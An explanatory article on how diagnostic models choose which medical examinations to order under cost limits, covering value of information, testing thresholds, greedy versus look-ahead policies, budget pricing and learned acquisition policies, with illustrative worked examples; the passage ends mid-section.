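# How a diagnostic model should choose medical examinations under cost limits, and what it should do when no further test is available

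## What does a diagnostic model decide when it can order examinations?

Sequential diagnosis means reaching a diagnosis through a series of examinations, using each result to choose the next. An examination here is anything that yields new information about the patient, from a question to a brain scan. Doctors have always diagnosed this way. A diagnostic model is a computer program that estimates which disease a patient has, and most such programs work only from findings that someone else has collected. A program that can also order examinations must decide which one to order next and when to stop.

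Suppose a 76-year-old woman comes to a district hospital because she keeps losing track of conversations. Her daughter worries that she has Alzheimer's disease. The hospital can run blood tests and pencil-and-paper tests of memory and attention, but the nearest positron emission tomography (PET) scanner is several hours away. PET tracks a radioactive tracer and can show the protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's.

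At each step, the model can order an examination, name a diagnosis, or stop with an unknown result. For instance, it might order a blood test to check for an underactive thyroid, a treatable cause of poor memory. The test result is then added to the patient's information, and the model chooses among the same three options again. If it stops with an unknown result, it names no disease and passes the case on, perhaps to a clinic that has the necessary scanner. The model's part in the case ends when it either names a diagnosis or stops with an unknown result.

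*Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) calls these moves continue, stop and defer. Not every system has all three. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 304 difficult published cases, in which the model can only ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis, so it cannot defer. That is reasonable for published cases with a known answer, but at the district hospital the model would have to guess once the useful local tests ran out.

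### The problem as state, actions, costs and stopping

After $t$ examinations the model knows how the patient first presented, $x_0$, which examinations $a_1, \ldots, a_t$ it has ordered, and their results $o_1, \ldots, o_t$. This history is the state:

$$s_t = (x_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$$

*CDPR* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a method for training diagnostic language models, uses this state in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice. In such a process, the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Each examination adds an entry to the history, and a diagnosis ends the episode. *MedAction* (2026) describes the same situation as partially observable, because the disease is present from the start but the model cannot see it. A ranked list of candidate diagnoses represents the model's belief about the disease.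 The two descriptions are compatible because the belief summarizes what the visible history implies about the hidden disease.

The model's possible actions are to order an examination that this hospital can run, give a diagnosis from its list, or answer "unknown". An acquisition policy is a rule that maps each state to an examination or to stopping.

Costs are harder to quantify because they include money, time, discomfort and sometimes risk, for the patient or the hospital, and a formula needs all of these on one scale. Nori and colleagues use dollars, counting $300 for each visit, however many questions the doctor asks, plus a price for each test from the list of a large US health system. They argue that money often reflects other burdens, such as invasiveness and waiting time, but it is a rough measure. For the woman at the district hospital, a PET scan also requires a day of travel, which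 the price doesn't include. Peng and colleagues apply separate penalties for the number of tests, their price, and any request for an unavailable test.

Stopping has a cost too. Gorry (1967), in *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, assigned a cost to every pair of diseases: the loss from deciding on disease $d$ when the patient really has disease $y$. Adding a charge for the unknown result, as Wu and Rus do, gives the quantity that a good policy should make as small as possible:

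$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(a_t) + \ell\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of examinations before the model stops, $c(a_t)$ is the cost of each, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over patients. The last term, $\ell$, is the misdiagnosis cost $L(d, y)$ if the model names a disease (zero if it is the right one), and a fixed charge $c_u$ if it returns "unknown". If $c_u$ is zero, the cheapest policy returns "unknown" for every patient without ordering any examinations, and if $c_u$ is very large, the model never returns "unknown". The same problem arises outside medicine. *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies*, a 2025 paper on the general problem, uses the example of a factory that pays to measure a bolt before passing or failing it.

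Wu and Rus look for the cheapest policy that meets two conditions, instead of adding misdiagnosis to the sum. The error rate among the patients it diagnoses must not exceed a limit, which was 25% in their trial. Its coverage, the share of cases in which it gives a diagnosis instead of an unknown result, must be at least 70%. Without the second condition, a model could keep its errors rare by returning "unknown" for nearly everyone. This approach avoids putting a price on a missed disease, but it counts every error the same, and overlooking a treatable thyroid problem is surely worse than confusing two dementias that call for the same care.

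The formulation is nearly sixty years old. Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, used symbolic logic, probability and value theory to explain how physicians reason. *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, a commentary, points out that computers of the time ran jobs in batches, so a program could not work through a case step by step with a doctor. Homer Warner's program for congenital heart disease, from the early 1960s, needed all the findings before it started. Gorry had an interactive time-sharing computer at MIT, and wrote a program that either requested a test or made a final decision, whichever had the lower expected cost. Gorry and Barnett (1968) introduced the idea to medical readers in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*. Their program covered 35 diseases and 57 signs and symptoms, according to Borst (1999), a commentary with the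 same title. As an example of misdiagnosis costs, Borst gives 1,000,000 for calling a malignant tumour benign and 100,000 for the reverse, and quotes the admission that setting such costs on a common scale is "undoubtedly extremely difficult". Borst found that most diagnostic programs in 1999 still took in all their findings at once.

### What a result does to a probability

To choose what to do next, the model needs to know how likely each disease is now and how an examination might change that. The probability of a disease before an examination is called the pre-test probability, and the probability after the result is called the post-test probability. The two are connected by the examination's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. If a test gives a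 score, someone has to choose the cut-off between positive and negative, and moving it raises either sensitivity or specificity and lowers the other.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients like this woman have Alzheimer's disease, and that the hospital's memory test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%. (These figures are for the arithmetic only and do not describe a real test.) Of the 40 with the disease, 32 test positive. Of the 60 without it, 15 test positive as well. So 47 patients test positive, and 32 of them, or 68%, have the disease. Bayes' rule is the general form of this count:

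$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.40}{0.80 \times 0.40 + 0.25 \times 0.60} \approx 0.68$$

If she had tested negative, her probability of having the disease would have dropped to 8 in 53, or about 15%. The probability after a test depends on both the test and the starting probability. If only 5% of the people tested have the disease, a positive result on the same test raises the probability to just 14%.

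Odds are easier to work with for a series of examinations. In *Lecture 11*, an MIT class on differential diagnosis, Szolovits shows that the odds after several findings equal the starting odds multiplied by each finding's likelihood ratio. For a positive memory test, this ratio is 0.80 divided by 0.25, or 3.2. A positive result raises the woman's odds from 40:60, about 0.67, to 2.13, which corresponds to the same 68% probability.

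The shortcut works only if the findings are independent once the disease is fixed. If the hospital gives her a second memory test with the same sensitivity and specificity and she fails that too, multiplying by 3.2 again raises her probability of disease to 87%. But if she failed both tests because she is hard of hearing, the second adds no information and the probability should stay at 68%. A model that multiplies anyway will grow more certain with every redundant test it orders. Strictly, this is a weakness of the shortcut, although Borst lists it as a weakness of Bayes' rule. Gorry's program also used Bayes' rule, but it let users declare which findings depended on each other.

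Most modern models skip the explicit multiplication and output a probability directly, but that probability may not be reliable. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 68% probability of having a disease, about 68 of them will have it. An overconfident model might give the same patients 95%. A policy that stops ordering examinations at 90% would then stop too early, and almost a third of the diagnoses would be wrong.

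A model also has to tell patients apart, because one that gives every patient in this group 40% is perfectly calibrated but useless. The usual measure of this ability is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wu and Rus used it to test whether a language model's own signal for when to stop could separate its right diagnoses from its wrong ones in emergency patients with abdominal pain. The signal scored 0.552. The probability that the model gave to its top diagnosis scored 0.715, and a separate program trained to predict the model's errors scored 0.853. Wu and Rus call these results exploratory because they had already seen the answers for these patients while developing the method. The model was also a small one from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest current systems. They do show that a model can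 be decent at naming diseases even though its stopping signal barely separates its right diagnoses from its wrong ones.

### Three assumptions of the usual classifier

Most published diagnostic models are classifiers that take the same set of findings for every patient and return one disease from a list. In their paper on *OpenClinicalAI*, a system for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out that this design assumes every patient has had the same examinations, every disease is on the list, and every hospital can run the examinations the model needs.

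Developers make the first assumption true by deleting patients with missing results or filling in the gaps. In a clinic, the gaps carry information. One patient has no brain scan because the doctor saw no reason for it, another because the hospital has no scanner, and the record shows the same blank for both. Nori and colleagues had a similar problem. When a model ordered a test that the published case did not mention, their simulation at first replied that the result was not available, which was a clue that the model was pursuing the wrong line of investigation. They switched to inventing plausible results.

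An evaluation that supplies all the findings also doesn't show whether a model could have found them itself. Nori and colleagues worry that such evaluations overstate competence, because they give a model no opportunity to settle on a diagnosis too soon or order examinations indiscriminately. Doing every examination can increase errors, although in theory extra information cannot make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average. When Wu and Rus forced their model to continue through every examination, its error rate was 34.3%, compared with 28.3% when it had read only the history of the illness.

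The second assumption holds in research because developers choose the patients, using inclusion and exclusion criteria to ensure that the people in the test data have the same diseases as those in the training data. A district hospital does not select its patients this way. A standard classifier divides 100% of the probability among the diseases it knows, so if the woman's memory trouble comes from a rare inflammation of the brain that is missing from the list, the classifier gives that disease's share to the others. More testing does not fix this, because a missing disease has, in effect, a pre-test probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule it stays at zero whatever the next result is. Gorry's program had a related problem with symptoms. If a patient with a bad cough also had a sore ankle, and the program treated a sore ankle as impossible in tuberculosis, it would have ruled out tuberculosis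 for good. Gorry sorted unrelated symptoms into separate groups, which helps with this problem but still assumes a complete list of diseases. Open-set recognition, by contrast, is classification that can also detect cases belonging to none of the categories seen in training.

The third assumption fails because hospitals have different equipment. Huang and colleagues note that some hospitals have PET, but most in underdeveloped areas do not. At the district hospital, a classifier trained with PET images is therefore missing an input. Filling in an average value lets the program run, but the woman's diagnosis is then based partly on a scan she never had.

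The failures also make each other worse. Without the scan, it is harder to tell whether the woman has a disease on the list or something else, so choosing examinations and detecting unlisted diseases become one problem. Huang and colleagues point out that open-set recognition handles only part of this problem because it ignores differences between patients and the limits of a hospital's equipment. Their system chooses among the examinations the hospital can run and can place a patient in an "unknown" category.

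## When is another examination worth its cost?

A model should order another examination if the result will, on average, improve the final decision by more than the examination costs. Suppose a patient at the district hospital has a 30% probability of a treatable disease. Missing the disease causes a loss of 100, and treating a patient who does not have it causes a loss of 25. (These figures and those for the tests below are illustrative.) Without further tests, the expected loss is 0.70 × 25 = 17.5 if the doctor treats and 0.30 × 100 = 30 if the doctor does not, so the doctor should treat.

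The two choices break even at the treatment threshold. If $M$ is the loss from a missed case and $N$ the loss from needless treatment, treating is better when the probability of disease is above

$$p^* = \frac{N}{M + N} = \frac{25}{125} = 0.20$$

The hospital can also run two tests before deciding. Test A costs 1 and has 95% sensitivity but only 50% specificity. Test B costs 8 and has 95% sensitivity and specificity. The costs are on the same scale as the losses, and the two results are independent given the patient's disease status.

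### Value of information and information gain

The value of information is the fall in expected loss from deciding after an examination instead of before it. For an examination $a$ in state $s$:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(a \mid s) = \min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d, Y) \mid s] - \mathbb{E}_o\left[\min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d, Y) \mid s, a, o]\right]$$

Here, $Y$ is the patient's true condition and $L(d, Y)$ is the loss from decision $d$. The first term is the expected loss of the best decision now. The second is the expected loss if the decision is made after seeing the examination's result $o$, averaged over the possible results by their probability. The first term minus the second, minus the cost $c(a)$, is the examination's net value. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, write the same idea in terms of utility and trace it to Howard's 1966 work.

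Of 1,000 patients like this one, 300 have the disease. Test A is positive in 285 of them and in 350 of the other 700. A positive result raises the probability of disease to 45% and a negative one lowers it to 4%, so the doctor treats only the patients who test positive. That leaves 15 missed cases and 350 needless treatments, an average loss of 10.25 per patient. Without a test the average loss is 17.5, so the value of A is 17.5 − 10.25 = 7.25. Test B also misses 15 cases but leads to only 35 needless treatments. This reduces the average loss to 2.375, so B's value is 15.125.

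Expected information gain leaves the decision out and measures how much an examination reduces uncertainty about the disease:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(a \mid s) = H(Y \mid s) - \mathbb{E}_o\left[H(Y \mid s, a, o)\right], \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

$H$ is the entropy in bits, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when two possibilities are equally likely. For this patient, the entropy starts at 0.88 bits. On average, examination A reduces it by 0.16 bits and examination B by 0.62.

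Both measures favour B here, but they can disagree because a result can reduce uncertainty without changing the treatment decision. If B is positive, the probability of disease is 89%, and test A would still provide 0.10 bits of information. But even a negative A would only lower the probability to 45%, well above the 20% threshold, so the doctor would treat either way. If B is negative, the probability is 2%, and a positive A would raise it to only 4%, so the doctor would not treat either way. The value of A is therefore zero after either result of B.

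Information gain also doesn't account for how much a result matters to the patient. For the woman with memory trouble, a perfect test that distinguished two equally likely dementias needing the same care would provide one bit of information but wouldn't change her care. A perfect test for a treatable cause with a 5% probability would provide less than 0.3 bits, but its value would be 5 using the losses above. Information gain is attractive because people can compute it without first agreeing on those losses.

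### The range in which testing pays

Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), turned this comparison into a rule for doctors. Below a "testing" threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above a "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing. Testing pays only in between. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and test cost $c$, setting the expected loss of testing equal to that of not treating gives the lower threshold, and setting it equal to that of treating gives the upper one:

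$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{N(1-\mathrm{Sp}) + c}{N(1-\mathrm{Sp}) + M\,\mathrm{Se}}, \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \frac{N\,\mathrm{Sp} - c}{N\,\mathrm{Sp} + M(1-\mathrm{Se})}$$

Test B is worth its cost when the probability of disease is between 9.6% and 54.8%, and test A when it is between 12.6% and 65.7%. As a test's cost rises, this range narrows from both ends until it closes at the treatment threshold, where the decision is hardest and a test helps most. Test B's range closes at a cost of 18, and no patient should have the test if it costs more.

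The thresholds also determine whether a second test is worth doing. The patient's starting probability of 30% is inside both tests' ranges, so either test is better than none. A positive result on A raises the probability to 45%, where B is still worth doing, and a negative result lowers it to 4%, where B isn't. If B is done first, the probability becomes either 89% or 2%, both outside A's range, so A is no longer worth doing.

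The formulas assume that each test has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. But many tests return a number, and the best cut-off for calling it positive depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this leads to too little testing, because a test is more useful when the doctor can adjust its cut-off than when the cut-off is fixed.

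### Which test should come first?

The thresholds say whether a test beats no test, but they don't say where to start. For that, one has to compare whole plans:

| Plan | Average test cost | Expected loss from wrong decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat without testing | 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| A alone | 1 | 10.25 | 11.25 |
| B alone | 8 | 2.375 | 10.375 |
| A and B for everyone | 9 | 2.375 | 11.375 |
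| A, then B only if A is positive | 6.08 | 3.36 | 9.44 |

The best plan starts with A, the cheap test, because it clears 365 of every 1,000 patients, who then don't need B, the expensive one. The other 635 go on to B, so the average test cost per patient is 1 + 0.635 × 8 = 6.08.

A one-step rule, also called greedy or myopic, compares tests as if each were the last. Test A has a net value of 7.25 − 1 = 6.25 and test B has 15.125 − 8 = 7.125, so the rule picks B. After B, test A has no value, so the rule stops at a total cost of 10.375, about 10% above that of the best plan. The calculation leaves out the savings from B tests that A would make unnecessary.

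Ranking the tests by value per unit of cost puts A first instead, with a score of 7.25 against 1.9 for B. If A is positive, B would reduce the expected loss by 10.9 at a cost of 8, so the model orders it. If A is negative, B would reduce the expected loss by only 2.7, which is less than its cost, so the model stops. The ratio rule finds the best plan in this case, but it can choose a much worse one under a fixed budget, as shown below.

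### Looking ahead

Look-ahead avoids the mistake by judging each test together with the best choices that could follow it. If $V(s)$ is the lowest expected total loss from state $s$ onwards, then

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\min_d \mathbb{E}[L(d,Y) \mid s],\ \min_a \left(c(a) + \mathbb{E}_o[V(s,a,o)]\right)\right\}$$

The model compares the expected loss of deciding now with that of ordering the best next test, working backwards from the states where no tests remain. After a positive A, treating at once has an expected loss of 13.8, while ordering B brings the total to 10.9, so the model orders B. After a negative A, stopping has an expected loss of 4.1, while ordering B would bring the total to 9.4, so the model stops. Weighting 10.9 and 4.1 by the probability of each result and adding A's cost gives an expected loss of 9.44 for ordering A.

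With two tests, this calculation takes a few lines. But each yes-or-no test can be positive, negative or not yet done, so $n$ tests produce $3^n$ states. Thirty tests produce about 206 trillion. Bernardino, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) faced a version of this problem. Their earlier method trained a separate estimator for every combination of tests, and the number of combinations doubles with each test added. Their newer method, described in *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies*, explores only the combinations that look promising.

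Faster computers don't solve the problem of choosing the best set of tests. Krause and Guestrin proved that even computing the value of a given set is intractable in general, including when the results are independent given the disease. Choosing the best set is harder still. They found an efficient exact method for variables that form a chain, such as temperature readings from one sensor over time, but a patient's possible tests rarely have this simple structure. Practical systems therefore look one or two steps ahead, or learn a policy from past cases.

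### When is greedy choice good enough?

The greedy rule comes with a guarantee if tests have diminishing returns. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, made this precise. Let $\Delta(a \mid s)$ be the expected benefit of adding test $a$ in state $s$. The problem is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(a \mid s) \geq \Delta(a \mid s')$$

whenever $s'$ contains all the results in $s$ and possibly more. In other words, a test's expected benefit never grows as other results come in. If no test has a negative expected benefit either, a greedy policy that orders $k$ tests achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the benefit of the best policy with $k$ tests. When costs differ, the rule has to rank tests by benefit per unit of cost.

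One of their applications is diagnosis with tests that never err, where each result rules out every disease inconsistent with it. The probability ruled out has diminishing returns, so greedy choice comes with a bound on the average number of tests. The bound is loose, however. If the rarest disease has a probability of 1%, it only guarantees that the greedy policy needs no more than about 31 times as many tests as the best one. (Older analyses of the same rule give tighter bounds.)

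Returns also diminish in the two-test example. Test B is worth 15.1 at the start, but 10.9 or 2.7 after test A, depending on A's result. The net-value rule still fails to find the best plan because the guarantee applies to benefit under a limit on testing, not to benefit minus cost.

Greedy choice can do much worse when tests are useful only together. Suppose a disease is present exactly when one of two yes-or-no markers is positive and the other is negative, and each marker is equally likely to be positive or negative. Neither marker alone gives any information about the disease, but the two together settle the diagnosis. A greedy policy values each test on its own, so it would stop without running either. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) shows that a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly with such tests. Golovin and Krause proved that without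 diminishing returns, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee results close to those of the best policy.

Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, used hospital records to estimate how common such combinations are in medicine. The measure was the sum of the tests' separate information gains divided by their joint gain, so a ratio below 1 indicates synergy. For groups of three test panels, the average was 0.995, which suggests that most combinations have little synergy. The lowest ratio among the 200 groups sampled was 0.705, and the true minimum could be lower. One of the more synergistic combinations was troponin, a marker of heart damage, with the hormone cortisol.

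Bingham proves that information gain from a fixed set of tests has diminishing returns when the results are independent given the disease. The value of information may not have diminishing returns even then, because it depends on whether the results move the patient's probability across the treatment threshold. Take a weak test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%. One negative result lowers the probability of disease from 30% to 20.5%, just above the threshold, so the test cannot change the decision and its value is zero. Negative results from two independent tests lower it to 13%, and the doctor would no longer treat. A model that looks only one step ahead and chooses tests by value would never order the first one. A model that chooses by information gain might order it, because its expected gain is 0.025 bits, and this is an advantage of the cruder measure.

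*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) shows that greedy information gain and greedy value of information can both perform poorly when tests make errors. The paper's alternative links each pair of hypotheses that call for different answers and picks the test expected to cut the most links, weighted by probability, so it ignores distinctions that don't affect the answer. In *Sequential Information Maximization*, Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015) later found a condition on the noise under which greedy information gain does have a guarantee. They also gave examples where it picks uninformative tests when the condition is too weak.

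### A fixed budget or a price on cost

So far, we have added each test's cost to the loss as a penalty, so every test lowers the score. Hospitals often work with a budget instead. Krause and Guestrin explain that under a budget, the cost of a test doesn't affect the score as long as there is enough money left to pay for it.

A cap on spending per patient can change the best plan. Suppose the cap is 8. Testing with A, and then with B if A is positive, costs 9 for patients who need both tests. That exceeds the cap, even though the plan's average cost is only 6.08, so the best plan is now B alone. The ratio rule does much worse because it selects A first, which leaves only 7, too little for B. Its expected loss from wrong decisions is 10.25, compared with 2.375 for B alone.

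A limit on average spending is more flexible, and the model can meet it by penalising the cost of testing. Suppose it minimises the loss from wrong decisions plus $\lambda$ times the cost of testing. When $\lambda$ is above 7.25, it orders no tests. Between 1.36 and 7.25 it uses A alone, between 0.51 and 1.36 it follows a positive A with B, and below 0.51 it gives everyone B. A hospital that can afford an average of 6.08 per patient can reach that average with any $\lambda$ between 0.51 and 1.36. Replacing a limit with a penalty in this way is called Lagrangian relaxation.

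Bingham applies it to a common rule for choosing tests, which scores each one by its information gain minus $\lambda$ times its cost and stops when no score is positive. The paper shows that this is the one-step greedy rule for the problem with a price, and bounds how far it can fall short under a hard cap $B$:

$$V_B \leq V(\pi_\lambda) + \lambda(B - B_\lambda) + \Delta_\lambda$$

$V_B$ is the most information that any policy can gather under the spending cap $B$, and $V(\pi_\lambda)$ is what the greedy policy gathers while spending $B_\lambda$ on average. A policy's score at price $\lambda$ is the information it gathers minus $\lambda$ times its spending. The gap between $V_B$ and $V(\pi_\lambda)$ is at most $\lambda$ times the unspent budget, $B - B_\lambda$, plus $\Delta_\lambda$, the greedy policy's shortfall from the best possible score. This holds because the best capped policy spends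 at most $B$, so its score is at least $V_B - \lambda B$. That score cannot exceed the best possible score, $V(\pi_\lambda) - \lambda B_\lambda + \Delta_\lambda$, and rearranging gives the bound.

The bound is only useful if $\Delta_\lambda$ is known, and computing it means solving the look-ahead problem that the greedy rule was meant to avoid. Bingham found zero shortfall in 97.3% of 600 small artificial problems, but measured it against the best fixed set of tests, chosen before any results came in. The two-test example would also show no shortfall by that standard, because B is the best fixed choice and the greedy rule picks it. The experiment therefore could not detect the saving that the greedy rule misses, which comes from ordering B only after a positive A.

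Bingham also tried the rule on MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital, with 202,971 admissions and 21 acute conditions. The model could choose among 30 panels of tests at 2026 prices from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. Ordering every panel would cost $408.80, but spending was capped at $30. With a cost penalty of 0.005, the model spent $27.07 on average and named the right condition in 26.5% of cases. Its macro-F1 was 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1; this measure penalises missed and false diagnoses and counts each condition equally. Without the penalty, the model spent the full $30 and scored 0.183. The penalty therefore saved about 10% of the money for a very small loss of accuracy, although accuracy was already low without it.

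That version of the model stopped when it was confident enough, which is not the stopping rule in the theory. On a sample of 2,000 patients, the theoretical rule gave these results:

| Price $\lambda$ (nats per dollar) | Average spending | Panels ordered | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $28.48 | 3.7 | 0.193 |
| 0.0025 | $25.81 | 3.4 | 0.189 |
| 0.005 | $20.32 | 2.6 | 0.176 |
| 0.01 | $9.38 | 1.1 | 0.128 |
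| 0.02 | $2.85 | 0.3 | 0.089 |
| 0.05 | $0 | 0 | 0.060 |

Almost all the saving comes from stopping earlier. When Bingham kept the cost-adjusted order of tests but made the model keep testing until it reached the budget, the model spent $28.52 and did no better than one that ignored cost. Scoring tests by information per dollar instead of information minus price made no measurable difference. The model could choose any test recorded during the admission, including those doctors ordered late in the stay, which makes the setting easier than a real decision on the first day.

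### Who sets the exchange rate?

Setting the price $\lambda$ to 0.005 nats per dollar means that the model will pay up to $200 for a nat of information. A hospital manager, let alone a patient, would find it hard to say whether that is a fair price. Bingham suggests that institutions adjust $\lambda$ to their own budgets, which they can do without retraining the model. The value used in the study was the one of six tested that gave the best macro-F1, a score that treats every condition as equally important. People would find it easier to debate a rate stated in terms of missed heart attacks or needless biopsies.

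Money is the easiest part of the cost to measure, but the amount depends on who is paying. A Medicare price is what an insurer pays, which can differ from the hospital's own cost or the patient's bill. Prices affect which tests a model orders. Bernardino and colleagues trained a policy on heart patients using each test's real price in Canadian dollars. The policy favoured cheap measurements and kept the expensive exercise test for difficult cases. When every test was assigned the same cost, it used the expensive tests more.

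Risk and discomfort have no set price. They also vary with the illness, so a procedure that is safe for one patient can be dangerous for another. Krause and Guestrin allow for this by letting a test's cost depend on the patient's true condition. Because that condition is unknown, the model has to average the cost over the diseases that are still possible.

The delay depends on the whole testing plan, because a second test often means a second visit. In the two-test example, starting with A and adding B when needed gives an average loss 0.93 lower than using B alone, and 63.5% of patients need B. If waiting for B adds a loss of more than about 1.5 for each of those patients, the hospital should start with B.

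The loss from a missed disease matters most, and it falls mainly on the patient. The cheapest plan overall misses 29 cases per 1,000 patients, compared with 15 for B alone. Its total cost is lower because it spends less on tests and leads to fewer needless treatments. Some patients would reject that trade. *The threshold model revisited*, a later reworking of the threshold approach, criticises the original for not explicitly including the decision-maker's values.

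A hospital has good reason to decide how to value its own money and scanner time, since it has to share them among all its patients. It has less claim to decide how much a patient should fear a missed disease. If this patient put the loss from a missed case at 200 instead of 100, the total for A followed by B would rise to 12.4 and the total for B alone to 11.9. B would then be the right first test, even though the patient's symptoms and the tests were the same.

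## How can a model learn which examination to order next?

The calculations so far assumed that we know how common the disease is and how often each test is positive. Nobody has all these figures for thirty tests and dozens of diseases, so a model has to learn from past patients which test to order. Machine-learning researchers call this problem active feature acquisition. A feature is one piece of information about a patient, such as a blood result, and acquiring it has a cost.

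A system that learns which examination to order next has a predictor, which turns whatever results are available into a probability for each disease, and an acquisition policy, which picks the next test or stops. Most methods either put a price on testing or cap the spending on each patient. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such systems, points out that earlier papers often compared methods built for one of these constraints with methods built for the other.

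### A predictor that accepts any set of results

At the district hospital, the predictor may have to work from a blood test alone, or from a blood test and two memory tests. Thirty tests can form about a billion sets, too many to train a separate predictor for each. Masked training teaches one network to handle them all. The developer takes the complete record of a past patient, hides a random selection of the results, and trains the network to predict the disease from the rest. Each time the developer reuses the record, they hide a new random selection. The network receives a zero in place of each hidden value, along with a mask, a list showing which values are real. Without the mask, it could not distinguish a result of zero from a test that nobody did.

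The number of results the developer hides during training matters. If the developer keeps or hides each of 30 results by coin flip, about 96% of the training examples will contain between 10 and 20 results, and the network will almost never train on only the one or two results available at the start of a visit. Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026) avoid this when training their policy in *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*. For each patient, they draw a rate between 0 and 1, then keep each result with that probability, so small and large sets come up about equally often.

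### Estimating the information gain of each test

*EDDI* (2018) chooses tests by simulating their results with a partial variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the available results into a short numerical summary and can generate plausible values for the missing ones. For the woman with memory trouble, the program would generate many plausible memory scores that fit her age and blood results, calculate how much each score would change the predicted diagnosis, and average these changes. After doing the same for every other available test, it would order the one with the highest average and replace the simulated values with the real result. Most of the arithmetic uses the compressed summary, where simple formulas apply. To account for cost, Schütz and colleagues rank the tests by estimated gain divided by cost.

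How well the method works depends on how realistic the simulated results are. Bernardino and colleagues tested EDDI on heart-ultrasound recordings from 248 people. Each of the five measurements was a whole waveform, and one waveform was little help in predicting the next. EDDI did much worse than methods that simulate nothing, although its public code, which was not designed for yes-or-no diagnoses, may explain part of the gap.

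Two later methods skip the simulation. DIME, by Gadgil and colleagues, trains a network to estimate the information gain of each test directly. This is possible with complete records, because the developer can hide a result, measure the predictor's loss, then reveal the result and measure how far the loss falls. The loss may rise for a single patient, but with a good predictor and a logarithmic loss, the average fall among similar patients is the information gain. GDFS, by Covert and colleagues, trains a network to output the choice of test instead, and in theory it converges to the same greedy rule. All three methods look only one step ahead, so they can miss tests that are useful only in combination.

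### Learning whole sequences by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can find such combinations because it scores a test by the outcome of the whole case. Each complete record serves as a practice patient. The policy orders tests one at a time, and the program reveals each recorded result, until the policy stops. Each test adds a penalty of its cost times the price $\lambda$, and the final prediction adds a penalty equal to its loss. Over many practice patients, the algorithm learns to estimate the total penalty that follows from each choice. This is the look-ahead calculation from the previous section, with estimates learned from records in place of known probabilities.

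Learning is difficult because the largest penalty comes at the end, so the algorithm has to work out which of several tests helped. Some methods add a small reward after each test for the information gained, which makes learning easier but also makes the policy greedier. JAFA, by Shim and colleagues (2018), trains the predictor and the policy together, so the predictor is trained on the sets of results that the policy collects.

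*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis* (2023) aims for a high F1 score instead of high accuracy. This makes sense for rare diseases, because a model can be 99% accurate on a disease with 1% prevalence by never diagnosing it. The researchers trained policies under 190 reward settings and kept those with the best F1 score at each level of spending, so a hospital can choose the best policy for its budget. The paper reports savings of up to 85% in testing costs on three clinical datasets.

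Bernardino and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis, minus $\lambda$ times the cost of the tests. Their method starts from the largest sets of tests and works backwards, fitting a separate regression for each set and each possible next test, so it never has to fill in a missing value. They decide which sets are promising enough to explore by assuming every patient will go on to get the best possible further tests, which is too optimistic. When tests were cheap, exploring sets at random worked better.

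With a limit of three tests per patient, Bernardino and colleagues' method beat EDDI on all three of the smaller datasets but did slightly worse than a method by Wang and colleagues, which sorts tests into fixed groups. When the aim was instead a low average cost, Bernardino and colleagues' policy was more accurate than Wang's at a similar cost on the 531 heart patients with real prices, because it seldom ordered the exercise test. Bernardino and colleagues also added a penalty for using many different sequences of tests. On the ultrasound data, the penalty reduced the policy to three sets of measurements, few enough for a doctor to check by eye, and the reward stayed about the same.

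To make training steadier, *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) replaces the all-or-nothing choice of a test with a smooth approximation during training. The algorithm can then calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the final loss, instead of estimating it from noisy trial and error.

### Copying a teacher that has every result

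Meng and colleagues use the complete records in a different way. For a past patient, the program knows the diagnosis and all the results, so it can calculate which test would have helped most. This calculation serves as the teacher. It adds each remaining test in turn and computes the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer:

$$b_a = \left\lVert f(x_{S \cup \{a\}}) - e_y \right\rVert^2$$

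Here $f$ is the predictor, $x_{S \cup \{a\}}$ is the set of results collected so far plus the result of test $a$, and $e_y$ is the prediction that puts 100% on the true disease, so a lower score is better. A second network, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's ranking using only the results collected so far, and the hospital would use only this network.

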